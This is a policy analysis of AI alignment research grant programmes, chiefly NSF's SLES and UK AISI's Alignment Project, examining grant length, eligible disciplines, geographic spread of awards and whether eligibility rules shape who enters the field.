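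None of the alignment programmes closely resembles HHMI. SLES offered grants of up to four years, but each was for a defined project. Alignment Project grantees report against milestones, often monthly, and DSIT can end a grant if it considers progress unsatisfactory. A researcher whose first idea fails in the second month of a five-month project has little time to try another.

These findings don't mean that every alignment grant should last five years. HHMI's scientists were already exceptional, and they got money, freedom, prestige and time together, so the study cannot isolate the effect of grant length. Alignment experiments can also go out of date when a new generation of models appears, and some questions take only a few months to answer. The findings probably apply best to theoretical work, where a researcher may spend a year on an approach before discovering that it doesn't work.

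For *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed about 4,000 academics at American universities and offered them hypothetical grants of randomly varied size and length. Longer grants made respondents slightly more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Longer and larger grants both slightly reduced respondents' emphasis on speed.

Myers and Tham also found that professors strongly preferred a larger grant to a longer one and would give up very little money for more time. This makes sense for someone whose university will keep paying her salary after the grant ends, but independent researchers living on the grant and postdoctoral researchers on fixed-term contracts have no such salary. The survey did not cover people at non-profits or start-ups, so it is a poor guide to what they would choose.

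Hypothetical choices may also differ from real ones. Even so, Myers and Tham's main conclusion is plausible for alignment. A grant's design may affect who applies more than it affects how the winners do their research. A six-month grant paid in arrears probably won't make a professor much more cautious, but it may deter a small laboratory from applying. Neither study tested this on alignment researchers.

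### Programmes that do not return

Someone who needs a year to learn the field can apply only if there is another call when she is ready. NSF announced both SLES deadlines in February 2023, so applicants had almost eleven months to prepare for the second. They also knew it was the last one planned.

In its guidance, the Alignment Project called the 2025 competition "Round 1", and UK AISI told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and resubmit them in later rounds.

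The second round, which the UK government had expected in summer 2026, did not open as planned, and UK AISI did not explain the change on the project's site. More than 700 first-round applicants had not received a grant, and any who spent the winter improving their proposals had no second round to submit them to. Newcomers who had turned down other work to prepare lost more than established professors, who could send the same idea to another funder.

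Short grants made the gap worse, since a six-month project that began in February 2026, when UK AISI announced the first awards, would have ended in August. UK AISI says grantees who need more money may request it by submitting a budget and explaining the expected benefits, but it does not guarantee an extension. The multi-agent call's funders also decide case by case whether to allow extra time without extra money.

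Companies and independent non-profits could apply to the Alignment Project. AISI expects to offer further "academic" grants but has not said whether these organisations could apply for them.

AISI's *Grants* also describes the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 for work on AI safety and security. Universities and non-profits in any country can apply for £50,000 to £200,000. The fund also pays monthly in arrears, with one advance payment possible in exceptional circumstances, so a small non-profit would face the same cash problem. AISI lists no closing date, but the last event it advertised for applicants was in June 2025, so the fund may no longer be taking applications.

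## Research scope and the disciplines it brings in

A call's definition of relevant work can shut out a discipline that its eligibility rules don't exclude. An economist at Princeton could have met every eligibility rule in SLES and still struggled to write a proposal that NSF would review. NSF wanted a description of an AI system's learned components and a plan for testing safety guarantees on a real system, and a study of AI companies' incentives would contain neither.

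### What NSF asked SLES applicants to show

NSF's computing directorate ran SLES, and all four programme officers came from it. NSF's directorates for engineering, mathematics and the social sciences did not sponsor the call.

Every proposal needed four labelled sections, and NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one:

- **Components:** the parts of the system that learn, and why they are appropriate
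- **Rationale:** what safety means for the system as a whole, in plain language, and why it is critical
- **Safety Plan:** the conditions under which the system is safe, and an automated or interactive technique for establishing how safe it is
- **Validation:** a plan to test the guarantees through simulation, prototypes and integration with an actual system

A control engineer could fill in these sections easily. Suppose her drone uses a neural network to recognise people. She could define safety as always staying at least two metres away from them, require this in winds of up to 10 metres per second, and test it in a simulator and then in a gym. Control theory is the study of how to keep a machine's behaviour within limits despite disturbances, and control engineers have worked on guarantees like this for decades.

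The sections also suit formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a precise specification under stated assumptions. NSF's examples of suitable techniques included program analysis, synthesis and verification, all standard tools in that field. Robust machine learning develops models that keep working when conditions differ from their training data. It matches several of NSF's examples of safety, such as resilience to rare extreme events and safe generalisation to unfamiliar settings.

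NSF left less room for other disciplines. It accepted safety claims based on experiments instead of proofs, and it was open to work on interpreting a model's internal logic. It also listed "reliability under human error" as a kind of safety, so a psychologist could have studied how tired doctors misread an AI system's warnings. She would still have needed a technique for measuring the system's safety, so she would probably have needed to work with a computer scientist.

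NSF excluded research on securing AI systems against adversaries, perhaps because it funds computer security through a separate programme. This ruled out defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. It probably did not rule out work on a model that deceives its own developers, since the threat there is the model itself. Security researchers would be good at studying such a model because they are used to assuming that an opponent will look for the weakest point, but the exclusion of their main subject gave them little reason to read the rest of the call.

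### The fields that AISI invited

AISI wrote the Alignment Project's agenda for people in particular disciplines. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a funding notice, lists 11 fields from most theoretical to most empirical. The first five are cryptography and information theory, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probability, and learning theory. The next three are evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning (training by reward), cognitive science, and interpretability. The last three are benchmark design, methods for post-training and elicitation, and empirical work on monitoring and red teaming (trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults).

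The agenda partly overlaps with SLES, where three of the first 11 project titles mention reinforcement learning. But cryptographers, complexity theorists, economists and cognitive scientists would have found the SLES template awkward.

In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI set out separate questions for each discipline and advised readers to go straight to their own. A complexity theorist, who studies what computers can work out with limited time or memory, could find a familiar problem without first reading the alignment literature. Some fields got more detailed questions, mostly because UK AISI and its collaborators had spent more time on them. UK AISI also deliberately chose areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated.

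Applicants could propose research that wasn't on the list, as long as it addressed how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions or how to build systems that don't attempt them. UK AISI had no preference between theory and experiment, and it accepted security research linked to AI safety.

When one applicant asked about international relations, governance and policy studies, UK AISI answered that non-technical applications were welcome if they fitted the project's priorities and passed the selection criteria. This differed from SLES, but only to a limited extent. None of the 11 fields is law or political science, so political scientists had to work out the connection for themselves. AISI was also looking for ways to reduce the risks from misaligned systems, and a history of arms control treaties might have seemed too remote from that aim.

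### When newcomers got help

UK AISI matches each shortlisted applicant with a research sponsor, an AISI researcher chosen according to the subject of the proposal, who can advise on scope, methods, risks and budget. This help is probably most useful to people from other disciplines. An economist, for example, might learn that their model assumes an AI system can't tell when someone is testing it, and fix the problem before the panel sees the proposal.

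This help came late in the process. Research sponsors also reviewed the initial expressions of interest, and only about one in eight were shortlisted. Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback. A newcomer therefore had to persuade an alignment specialist with a short form before getting a specialist's advice. About 59% of shortlisted proposals won grants.

AISI could have reached more outsiders by offering advice before the first deadline. Giving 800 applicants an hour each would have taken one person about 20 working weeks, but AISI could have limited the offer to people with no previous alignment work.

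### An economics project and a physics project

The Alignment Project funds researchers who come to alignment from other disciplines. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead one of its grants, on mechanism design and information design. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. In one kind of auction, for example, the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them. Information design is about choosing what people know when they make decisions.

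A developer has a similar problem with an AI system if she can't see what it is aiming for but can set its rules and control its information. According to UK AISI, the economists will model how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs this creates. They will also study "memory design", because a developer can make an AI system forget. For instance, an examiner could ask a model to assess the same computer code twice, with no memory of its first answer as a human auditor would have, and compare the results.

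Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, both at Stanford, lead the other project. Silverstein is a theoretical physicist, and Ganguli is an applied physicist who has long worked on neural networks. They study the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training to reduce its errors. Many parameter settings can give similarly low errors, and developers find it hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach.

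An ordinary optimiser behaves somewhat like a ball that rolls downhill and loses energy to friction until it stops. Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, developed Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball never loses energy but spends most of its time in the low areas. The share of time it spends in each area follows a known probability distribution, so a developer could in principle predict which solutions are likely.

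Silverstein and Ganguli will test the method at a larger scale, including by checking whether a change to the attention blocks of a transformer (the design behind most language models) speeds up training. They will also test whether a developer can use the predictability to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. This second step is much less certain, because knowing the odds of each outcome helps only if the developer can tell which outcomes are aligned.

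Researchers in both projects are applying their existing methods to a new problem. This is a bigger change of field for the economists, since Silverstein and Ganguli were already working on machine learning.

### Which disciplines won grants

Sorting every award by the lead's department would be the best way to measure the disciplinary mix. The first-round SLES announcement does not name the leads, but its project summaries let readers classify the awards by topic.

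| Main topic | SLES awards, first round | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, robots, power grids and other autonomous systems | 5 | Princeton's supervisor that monitors robots and intervenes when needed |
| General methods for learning safely or handling unfamiliar conditions | 4 | Wisconsin's methods for detecting data unlike the training data |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard's theory of checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT |

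Some projects could go in more than one row. For example, a Pennsylvania team has a general method for safe reinforcement learning, but NSF says the team combines expertise in reinforcement learning, formal methods, machine learning theory and robotics. These are nearly the same fields that the call's wording favoured. None of the 11 summaries mentions economics, psychology or any other social science as a source of methods.

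A project's topic is only a rough guide to the researcher's department. Georgia Tech's later SLES grant went to an aerospace engineer, so the computing directorate's money reached other engineering departments. The list of winners also doesn't show whether social scientists applied and were rejected or never applied.

For the Alignment Project, UK AISI reports that the 60 projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. It doesn't say how many belong to each, and one project per field would be enough to make the statement true. UK AISI's announcement and the grantees' own institutions identify who is behind at least six of the projects:

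| Lead or organisation | Discipline or type of institution |
|---|---|
| Bergemann and Morris | Economics |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | Physics and applied physics |
| Linglong Kong, University of Alberta | Statistics |
| Bei Jiang, University of Alberta | Statistics |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | AI research institute in Germany |
| LawZero | AI safety non-profit |

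The three researchers in Germany study whether models can detect that someone is testing them. Their grant pays for five people to work full time for two years, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026).

UK AISI chose three of these six to illustrate the range of its grants, and the others come from institutions that publicised their success, so the six are not a random sample. At least four projects have leads from outside computer science, but the total could be just four or many times that.

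A lead's discipline also doesn't reliably show whether she is new to alignment. Kong and Jiang are statisticians, but Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, describes both as its fellows and as holders of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. LawZero's purpose is to build safe AI, so it is not a newcomer. The award announcements don't list earlier publications, so they don't show whether the others are new to alignment.

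A proper check would look for alignment work in the papers each lead published before the call. The result would depend heavily on how alignment is defined. Many SLES winners were probably already in the field if robustness research counts, but most were probably new to it if the definition covers only research on systems that pursue unintended goals.

The awards are consistent with the idea that a programme's research scope affects which disciplines it brings in, but they don't prove it. The two programmes also differed in country, eligible organisations and timing. By 2025, two years after the first SLES deadline, many more economists and physicists had used a language model, and they might have applied to a broader American call too.

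### How much it costs to change a scientist's topic

Economists have measured how far money can move scientists to new subjects, though in medicine rather than AI. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses data from NIH, which runs open competitions and also issues targeted calls that reserve money for particular topics. Myers examined which scientists applied to which calls, and how much the money and the topic each affected their decisions.

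Myers measured the distance between a scientist and a call with an algorithm that compares the wording of the scientist's earlier papers with the call's objectives. Shared terms count for more if they are rare. The analysis covered about 20.2 million pairs of scientists and calls. On average, a scientist had about a 5.5 in 10,000 chance of applying to a given call.

Larger sums also attract more competitors, which makes a call less appealing, so Myers adjusted for the competition each scientist could expect. In one version of the adjusted model, a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's earlier work raised the chance of an application by about 17.5 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more money raised it by about 4.1 in 10,000. The effect of similarity was concentrated among the scientists nearest to the topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*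 (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers calculated that a scientist would need about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from her past work. The abstract of a working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the increase at $1 million a year.

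One standard deviation is not a big change. In Myers's examples, for a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, a dengue vaccine for monkeys is one standard deviation closer than average, and a new way of tracking genetic changes in viruses is one standard deviation further away. Moving half the distance between those two projects requires the fourfold increase.

NIH paid a much smaller premium than that. Its targeted grants were only about 9% larger in their first year than open grants in the same research area. It seems to have attracted mostly people who were already close to the topic, but Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

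### Could an alignment grant pay for the move?

If Myers's dollar figure applied to alignment, none of the main programmes would pay enough. If an extra $1 million quadruples a scientist's funding, she started with about $333,000 a year and would need $1.33 million. Averaged over their full length, the largest grants provide about $375,000 a year in SLES, $500,000 in the multi-agent call and $665,000 in the Alignment Project.

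The fourfold ratio may be a better guide than the dollar figure, because mathematicians usually have much smaller grants than biologists. If a mathematician's grants normally pay $80,000 a year, four times that is $320,000, which all three programmes could provide.

Her chance of winning also matters, because Myers's ratio refers to expected funding. If she usually wins one application in four, each application brings her an expected $20,000 a year, and four times that is $80,000. The Alignment Project funded about 7.5% of its applications, so at those odds she would need a grant of about $1.07 million a year for her expected funding to reach $80,000.

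| Applicant | Grant needed per year | Programmes that offered enough |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical scientist who usually gets $333,000 | $1.33 million | None |
| Mathematician who usually gets $80,000, with her usual odds | $320,000 | All three |
| The same mathematician, with odds of 7.5% instead of 25% | $1.07 million | None |

A first-round applicant to the Alignment Project could not have calculated this accurately, because UK AISI gave no estimate of the success rate. She might have applied because she overestimated her chances.

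Researchers probably need less money to change topic in theoretical fields than in medicine. A single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, while Bergemann and Morris can study AI systems with the mathematics they already know. They still have to learn how AI systems work and give up time for other economics, and Myers's study can't separate demands like these from the cost of equipment.

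Measuring distance by comparing wording could also overstate how far an economist moves by applying an old theorem to language models, because the work uses many new words but few new methods. AISI wrote questions in the language of economics, which made it easier for economists to see how small the move could be.

Myers's estimate also describes a typical scientist, but a grant programme can succeed with unusual ones. AISI needed only a few economists to work on alignment, and it could look for those who were already curious or worried about AI and for whom a grant of ordinary size was enough.

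## Where the grants went

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications to the first round of the Alignment Project, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The winning projects came from only eight countries. AISI's figures suggest that Systemic AI Safety Grants were about as hard to win as Alignment Project grants.

| Stage | Alignment Project, first round | Systemic AI Safety Grants |
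|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800 | More than 300 |
| Shortlisted | 101 (about 13% of applications) | 82 (about 27% of applications) |
| Funded | 60 (about 59% of the shortlist) | 20 (about 24% of the shortlist) |
| Overall success rate | About 7.5% | About 6.7% |

The rates based on applications are slightly too high, because AISI gives both totals only as "more than" or "over" a round number.

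The two programmes made their cuts at different stages. More than half of the applicants on the Alignment Project's shortlist received a grant, compared with one in four shortlisted applicants for a systemic grant. About 94% of the Alignment Project's rejections came at the first stage, so most of the drop in the number of countries probably happened there too.

### Ten of the 60 projects

UK AISI's announcement links to a full list of awardees but gives no totals by country, and the UK government's press release does not name the eight countries. The table covers only the ten projects that UK AISI, CIFAR, Stanford and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen describe in their announcements.

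| Country | Projects | Where the leads work |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 5 | University of Toronto (2), University of Alberta (2), LawZero (1) |
| United States | 4 | Stanford (3), Yale and MIT (1) |
| Germany | 1 | ELLIS Institute Tübingen |

*MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, a notice from Stanford's department of management science and engineering (MS&E), describes two of the Stanford projects. In one, Ben Van Roy is building a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned AI system that poses a catastrophic risk. In the other, John Duchi leads a study of what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. Van Roy is also on that team, so he has a role in two of the 60 grants.

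Eight of the ten projects are at universities, one is at a research institute and one is at a non-profit. None is at a company. These ten are a poor sample of all the funded projects. None is British, almost certainly because of who published news of their grants, since AISI leads the programme and British universities could apply. Canada's share is large because CIFAR announced its four projects together.

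Canada's share is also larger by number of awards than by money. Brooks reports that each of the four CIFAR projects gets $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The four projects are about 7% of the awards, but CIFAR's entire commitment of up to $1 million is less than 3% of the £27 million, even if the commitment is in US dollars.

The awards were also concentrated by institution. Three of the 60 projects were at Stanford, so at most 58 organisations led a project, or about 12% of the 466 that applied.

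### What the fall from 42 countries to eight shows

A country can easily receive no grants by chance if few of its researchers apply. If every application independently had a 7.5% chance of success, and so a 92.5% chance of failure, the chance that all n of a country's applications failed would be 0.925^n.

| Applications from a country | Chance of no award |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 10 | 46% |
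| 19 | 23% |
| 50 | 2% |

If each of the 42 countries had sent 19 applications, all equally likely to succeed, about 32 countries would have won a grant. Only eight did, so either some countries sent far more applications than others, or their applications succeeded at different rates, or both.

Uneven application numbers alone could produce this result only if they were extremely uneven. Suppose six countries sent 120 applications each and the other 36 shared the remaining 80. If every application had the same chance of success, about 12 countries would win a grant on average, and eight or fewer would win one only about 6% of the time. For the average to fall to eight, about five countries would have to send nearly all the applications, and the other 37 would have to send one each. Success rates therefore probably differed between countries too.

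Part of the drop could also come from how AISI counted countries. A proposal from London with partners in Nairobi and Lima might add three countries to the total for applications but only one to the total for winners, if the second total includes only the host organisation's country. AISI does not explain in either announcement how it counted partners.

Only counts of both applications and awards by country could settle the matter, and even those would show little about small countries. A country with 20 applications should expect one or two awards, but would get none by chance about 21% of the time. Grouping countries by region would help, because a region with 200 applications should expect 15 awards and would win seven or fewer by chance less than 2% of the time. AISI could publish regional figures for each stage without identifying individual applicants.

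A low success rate would still not prove the selection was unfair, because the proposals might have been weaker. To check, AISI would have to compare proposals with similar scores, or ask reviewers to score some without seeing the applicants' names and institutions.

### Possible causes

The most likely main cause is that trained researchers are concentrated in a few countries, though the evidence is indirect. The ten identified projects are mostly at universities with large, well-established research departments, which can prepare more proposals and probably better ones. But researchers move, and according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen, two of its three project leaders joined in September and October 2025, close to the application deadline. If theirs was Germany's only award, Germany might have won nothing if they had taken jobs in another country.

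AISI's test of team capability would tend to reinforce this concentration, because people in countries with little AI safety research have had fewer chances to build a record in the field. The known winners had strong records. Bergemann and Morris hold named professorships, and the three Tübingen researchers all lead groups that work on AI safety. AISI has not said how many applications failed on capability, so the effect of this test is not documented.

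CIFAR's reserved money is firm evidence of a national preference. It raised the number of Canadian awards but probably not the number of countries represented. Canada would have been among the eight countries anyway because of LawZero's grant, which seems to have come from another funder.

Some of the British government's money went abroad. ELLIS names DSIT as the source of its grant. This is only one case, but it suggests that foreign applicants did not have to rely on private funders.

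Due diligence probably explains few of the rejections. The Alignment Project's timetable left one week between the application deadline and the shortlist, which is hardly enough to check the finances of 466 institutions. If the full checks came later, they can account for at most 41 of the roughly 740 rejections. They could still have left a country without a grant if its only shortlisted proposal came from a small laboratory. They may also have discouraged people from applying, which a count of rejections would not show.

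The evidence that personal networks influenced where the grants went is at most suggestive. The UK AI Security Institute lists seven expert advisers, and at least six work at North American institutions: Boston University, Redwood Research, New York University, Berkeley, the Université de Montréal and Carnegie Mellon. The seventh, Sydney Levine, is at Google DeepMind. The advisers may have told colleagues about the call, or steered it towards questions their colleagues already studied.

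One adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which won a grant. The advisers' published role is to guide the programme's direction and research focus, not to choose the winners, so this overlap is not in itself evidence of favouritism. In a small field, many people qualified to advise a programme will have ties to an applicant.

Fast shortlisting could have helped well-known applicants more than the advisers did. If AISI kept to its timetable, its staff assessed more than 160 expressions of interest per working day. A reviewer with a few minutes for each form may give a familiar university the benefit of the doubt and reject an unfamiliar one. The systemic grants had more than 150 external reviewers for far fewer applications. There is no direct evidence that haste affected the Alignment Project's results, but AISI could reduce the risk by adding just two weeks to shortlisting.

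Language is the most speculative of these causes. AISI wrote its guidance in English, and a short form favours applicants who can explain a complicated idea clearly in a few hundred words. Germany's award is weak evidence against this, because AI researchers there usually publish in English.

### NSF's awards across the United States

The 15 institutions that NSF named in the first round of SLES grants are all in the United States, across 13 states. California had institutions in three of the 11 projects, and Illinois, Pennsylvania and Virginia had institutions in two each. Arizona, Georgia, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, New Jersey, Ohio, South Carolina and Wisconsin each had an institution in one project.

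Partnerships account for some of this spread. Counting only the first institution named on each project reduces the total to nine states, leaving out Arizona, Georgia, Ohio and South Carolina. The two later grants that were, or probably were, from SLES went to Georgia Tech and the University of Illinois, so they add no new states to the full count.

Public universities make up 11 of the 15 institutions, and the only private universities are Harvard, Princeton and the University of Pennsylvania. Stanford and MIT are not among the 15, although their researchers later led Alignment Project grants.

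No institution in New York or Texas appears either, but there were too few awards for that to mean much. If a state's universities had sent 8% of the proposals, and all proposals were equally good, there would be about a 40% chance that those universities led none of the 11 projects. NSF's announcement does not give the number of proposals, so NSF's success rate cannot be compared with AISI's.

Eleven American projects were thus spread across more states than 60 Alignment Project grants were across countries. This fits the view that awards spread out when applicants work under similar conditions, since American universities share a language and a federal research system. But the evidence is weak, because many American states have several large research universities and some of the 42 countries may have none.

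### The systemic grants inside Britain

All 20 systemic grants have a British organisation named first. Sixteen went to England, three to Scotland, one to Northern Ireland and none to Wales. Oxford is named first on three projects, and Edinburgh and King's College London on two each, so these three universities account for more than a third of the grants.

Universities are named first on 17 of the 20 projects. The organisations named first on the other three are the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), the company Newton's Tree, and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive (the workplace safety regulator).

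Granted AI's *UK AISI awards 20 systemic AI safety grants* states that lead investigators had to be in the UK, which may explain why no foreign organisation came first. Granted AI is a grant search company, so its statement is weaker evidence than AISI's own rules would be, but the list of winners is consistent with it.

The list of winners isn't enough to establish that such a rule existed. If 20% of applications had foreign leads and every application had an equal chance, the probability of British leads winning all 20 grants would have been about 1%. If 10% had foreign leads, it would have been about 12%. AISI reports that some applications came from abroad, but doesn't say how many or whether those applicants were leads or partners.

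### The AI Safety Fund and the multi-agent call

The AI Safety Fund's 11 grants went to at least three countries: the United States, Canada and the UK. The Frontier Model Forum values them at more than $5 million in total, an average of at least $455,000. That is about a quarter less than the Alignment Project's average of about £450,000.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's page for the multi-agent safety call lists no awards. Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and the foundation expected to notify applicants that autumn. The first list of winners might understate the number of foreign ones, because a foreign university's charity check could last until the end of January 2027 if it began on 1 November.

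## Do eligibility rules decide who enters alignment work?

The argument that eligibility rules shape the alignment field has four premises:

- Some of the people a rule excludes would have applied with competitive proposals.
- They have no other route to funding.
- A grant would change what they work on.
- They would stay in alignment research after the grant ended.

An eligibility rule keeps someone out of alignment work only if that person would have won a grant, could not have found the money elsewhere, would not have done alignment research anyway, and would have stayed in the field after the grant ended. A rule may therefore keep far fewer people out of the field than out of the competition. Suppose a funder drops its location rule and receives 200 extra applications from abroad. At the Alignment Project's success rate of 7.5%, 15 of them win. If half of the 15 could have found the money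 elsewhere, half of the others would have done alignment research anyway, and half of those left drop the subject when the grant ends, the field gains about two people. These fractions are invented, and the real gain could be much larger. But on a fixed budget the 15 would also displace 15 domestic applicants, some of whom might have stayed in the field too.

### Competitive researchers whom the rules exclude

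At least ten of the Alignment Project's 60 grants went to organisations in Canada, the United States and Germany. If AISI had accepted only hosts in its own country, as NSF does, none of these organisations could have applied. This is strong evidence that location rules exclude researchers whose proposals are good enough to win.

Open Philanthropy's grants allow a closer comparison because it funded safety research both through NSF and on its own. In an earlier round that it ran itself, it recommended $15.7 million for alignment projects on deep learning systems and named 23 recipients. Three were at universities outside the United States: Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia University in Montreal, Roger Grosse at the University of Toronto and David Krueger at the University of Cambridge. None of these universities could have submitted a SLES proposal.

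NSF's location rule would have removed 13% of the names on that list. The list may be incomplete, and it doesn't show how many foreigners applied or how much each recipient got.

A researcher who wins one competition might still lose another. Belilovsky and Grosse received their grants for interpretability, and many interpretability projects would not meet NSF's testing requirements. The evidence also comes almost entirely from well-known universities in rich countries. Most countries with applicants to the Alignment Project had no winner. An applicant in Santiago or Nairobi could still be competitive, but no such winner has been identified.

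A restrictive rule does not stop a programme from finding new people either. The first SLES winners included teams at Harvard, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, none of which appear on Open Philanthropy's list.

### Other routes to funding

Belilovsky and Grosse are good alignment researchers who work in Canada, but they are poor examples of people the SLES rule kept out of the field, because Open Philanthropy had already funded them. Most of the Alignment Project's known foreign winners also had other funders they could apply to. If a British fund turns away a Stanford professor, for example, the professor can apply to NSF.

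People outside the United States can get money from several funders that make grants on their own. The most open is Coefficient Giving, whose *Career development and transition funding* is available to individuals in any country and at any career stage. Proposals can be no longer than 250 words, and Coefficient Giving aims to review applications within six weeks. The funding pays for graduate study, independent study and unpaid internships, which covers much of the training that the Alignment Project excluded. A professor in a technical field can also ask for a year's sabbatical to explore AI safety.

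EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts applications from individuals and new organisations. It started with about $1 million, enough for about 23 grants of the old average size.

Larger sums have come through occasional calls. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on technical AI safety offered roughly $40 million in 2025, twice the whole SLES budget, and encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* was open to individual researchers, teams and institutions worldwide. Among companies, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for Tinker,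 the company's model-training service.

| Route | What it offers | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, career transition | Study, career changes and sabbaticals | Open, with no deadline |
| Transformative AI Fund | Grants typically below $150,000 | Open, with no deadline |
| Thinking Machines | Up to $50,000 in computing credits | Opened August 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to more than $5 million, for one to three years | Closed May 2026 |
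| Open Philanthropy, technical safety | Typically $50,000 to $5 million | Closed April 2025 |

The routes still open at the end of 2026 mostly suit one person or a small project. A professor abroad who wants $500,000 to hire two postdoctoral researchers would have to wait for another large call or attract a grantmaker's attention. Attracting attention may be getting more important, since Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026 and its staff have moved part of their time from that call to proactively finding and filling gaps.

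The professor could also join an organisation that already has a grant. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a $108 million base and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. Resolution is recruiting theorists, engineers and operations staff, and says it pays well above academic and non-profit norms. Employees don't need a host organisation, a fiscal sponsor or a registration number. Resolution also plans to spend a small part of the base on grants for alignment research elsewhere.

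A job is an imperfect substitute for a grant, though, because the employer chooses the research agenda and the employee may need a visa. A professor who took one would also have to give up her post and stop training students in her own country. People willing to move have plenty of alternatives to a co-funded grant, so the exclusion matters most to established researchers who want to stay in a country with no alignment funder.

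### A $500 grant after the Soviet collapse

The best evidence on what small foreign grants do for individual scientists comes from the former Soviet Union, where public research money largely disappeared after 1991. In 1993 a foundation created by the financier George Soros gave more than 26,000 scientists $500 each, about a year's salary. To pay them quickly, it used an eligibility rule instead of peer review. Scientists with three papers in approved journals since 1988 got the money if they applied and signed a few declarations, including one that they intended to spend most of the year on their research.

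In *Saving Soviet Science* (2011), the economist Ina Ganguli used this rule as a natural experiment. If two similar physicists each published two papers in 1992, one whose previous paper appeared in 1988 would qualify, while one whose previous paper appeared in 1987 would not. If many such pairs look alike before 1993 and differ afterwards, the grant is the likely cause. Because many eligible scientists never applied, qualifying raised the chance of holding a grant by only 15 percentage points, and Ganguli adjusted her estimates for this.

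For scientists near the cutoff, a grant added about 4.8 papers between 1994 and 2002, compared with an average of 3.5 for those who just missed it. It also raised the share still publishing in 1998–2002 by about 40 percentage points, from a base of 50%. The grant helped keep scientists in science only outside Moscow. Those in Moscow had better-paid alternatives and more foreign organisations to ask for money. The grant did make Moscow scientists who kept publishing less likely to emigrate.

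This is unusually direct evidence that an eligibility rule can determine who stays in a field. Some scientists probably left research because a paper came out in 1987 rather than 1988.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Ganguli's adjustment multiplies a small difference between the groups by almost seven, along with any error in it. She also counts people as having left science if they stopped publishing in the journals she tracked. Conditions were also extreme, since $500 will not keep a scientist in research anywhere today. The published version, *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), draws the suitably narrow conclusion that research grants can have high returns when funding is scarce relative to the number of trained scientists. That applies much more to an independent researcher with no domestic funder than to a professor in Toronto.

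### Dutch applicants just above and below the line

Early grants have a different effect where scientists have salaries and other funders. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied €250,000 grants that the Dutch national research funder awards to people with recent doctorates. The funder scores every proposal and funds all those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical on paper, so the sociologists compared what happened to them later.

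| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Eight years later, applicants who had narrowly won the €250,000 grant had received about €180,000 more in later grants than those who had narrowly missed it. But winning had not led them to publish more or earn more citations. Reviewers may have been impressed by the earlier award, or the winners may have had more time to write a good second proposal.

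Part of the gap arose because unsuccessful applicants applied less often afterwards. Bol and colleagues found that they were no more likely than the winners to have left academia or the country. Based on the percentages in the table, about a quarter of those who missed narrowly and applied again were successful. If those who missed narrowly had applied as often as the winners, with the same success rate, about 15% would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%, closing a little under a third of the gap.

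Everyone in the Dutch study was eligible, so it measures the effect of winning, not of being allowed to apply. It also covers only one country, where a single programme dominates early-career funding, so the effect may well be smaller elsewhere. Still, if one narrow rejection discourages people this much, a rule that bars them from applying could plausibly do the same.

The two studies make the second premise, that excluded people have no other funding, more important than it first seems. The grants changed how much science people produced where money was desperately short, but not in the Netherlands. If an excluded researcher can get funding elsewhere, a co-funded grant probably also does less to change her work.

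### Changing subject and staying

Neither study measured whether a grant moved anyone to a new subject. Myers's work on medical research suggests that such moves are expensive, and an alignment grant might only pay people for work they already planned to do.

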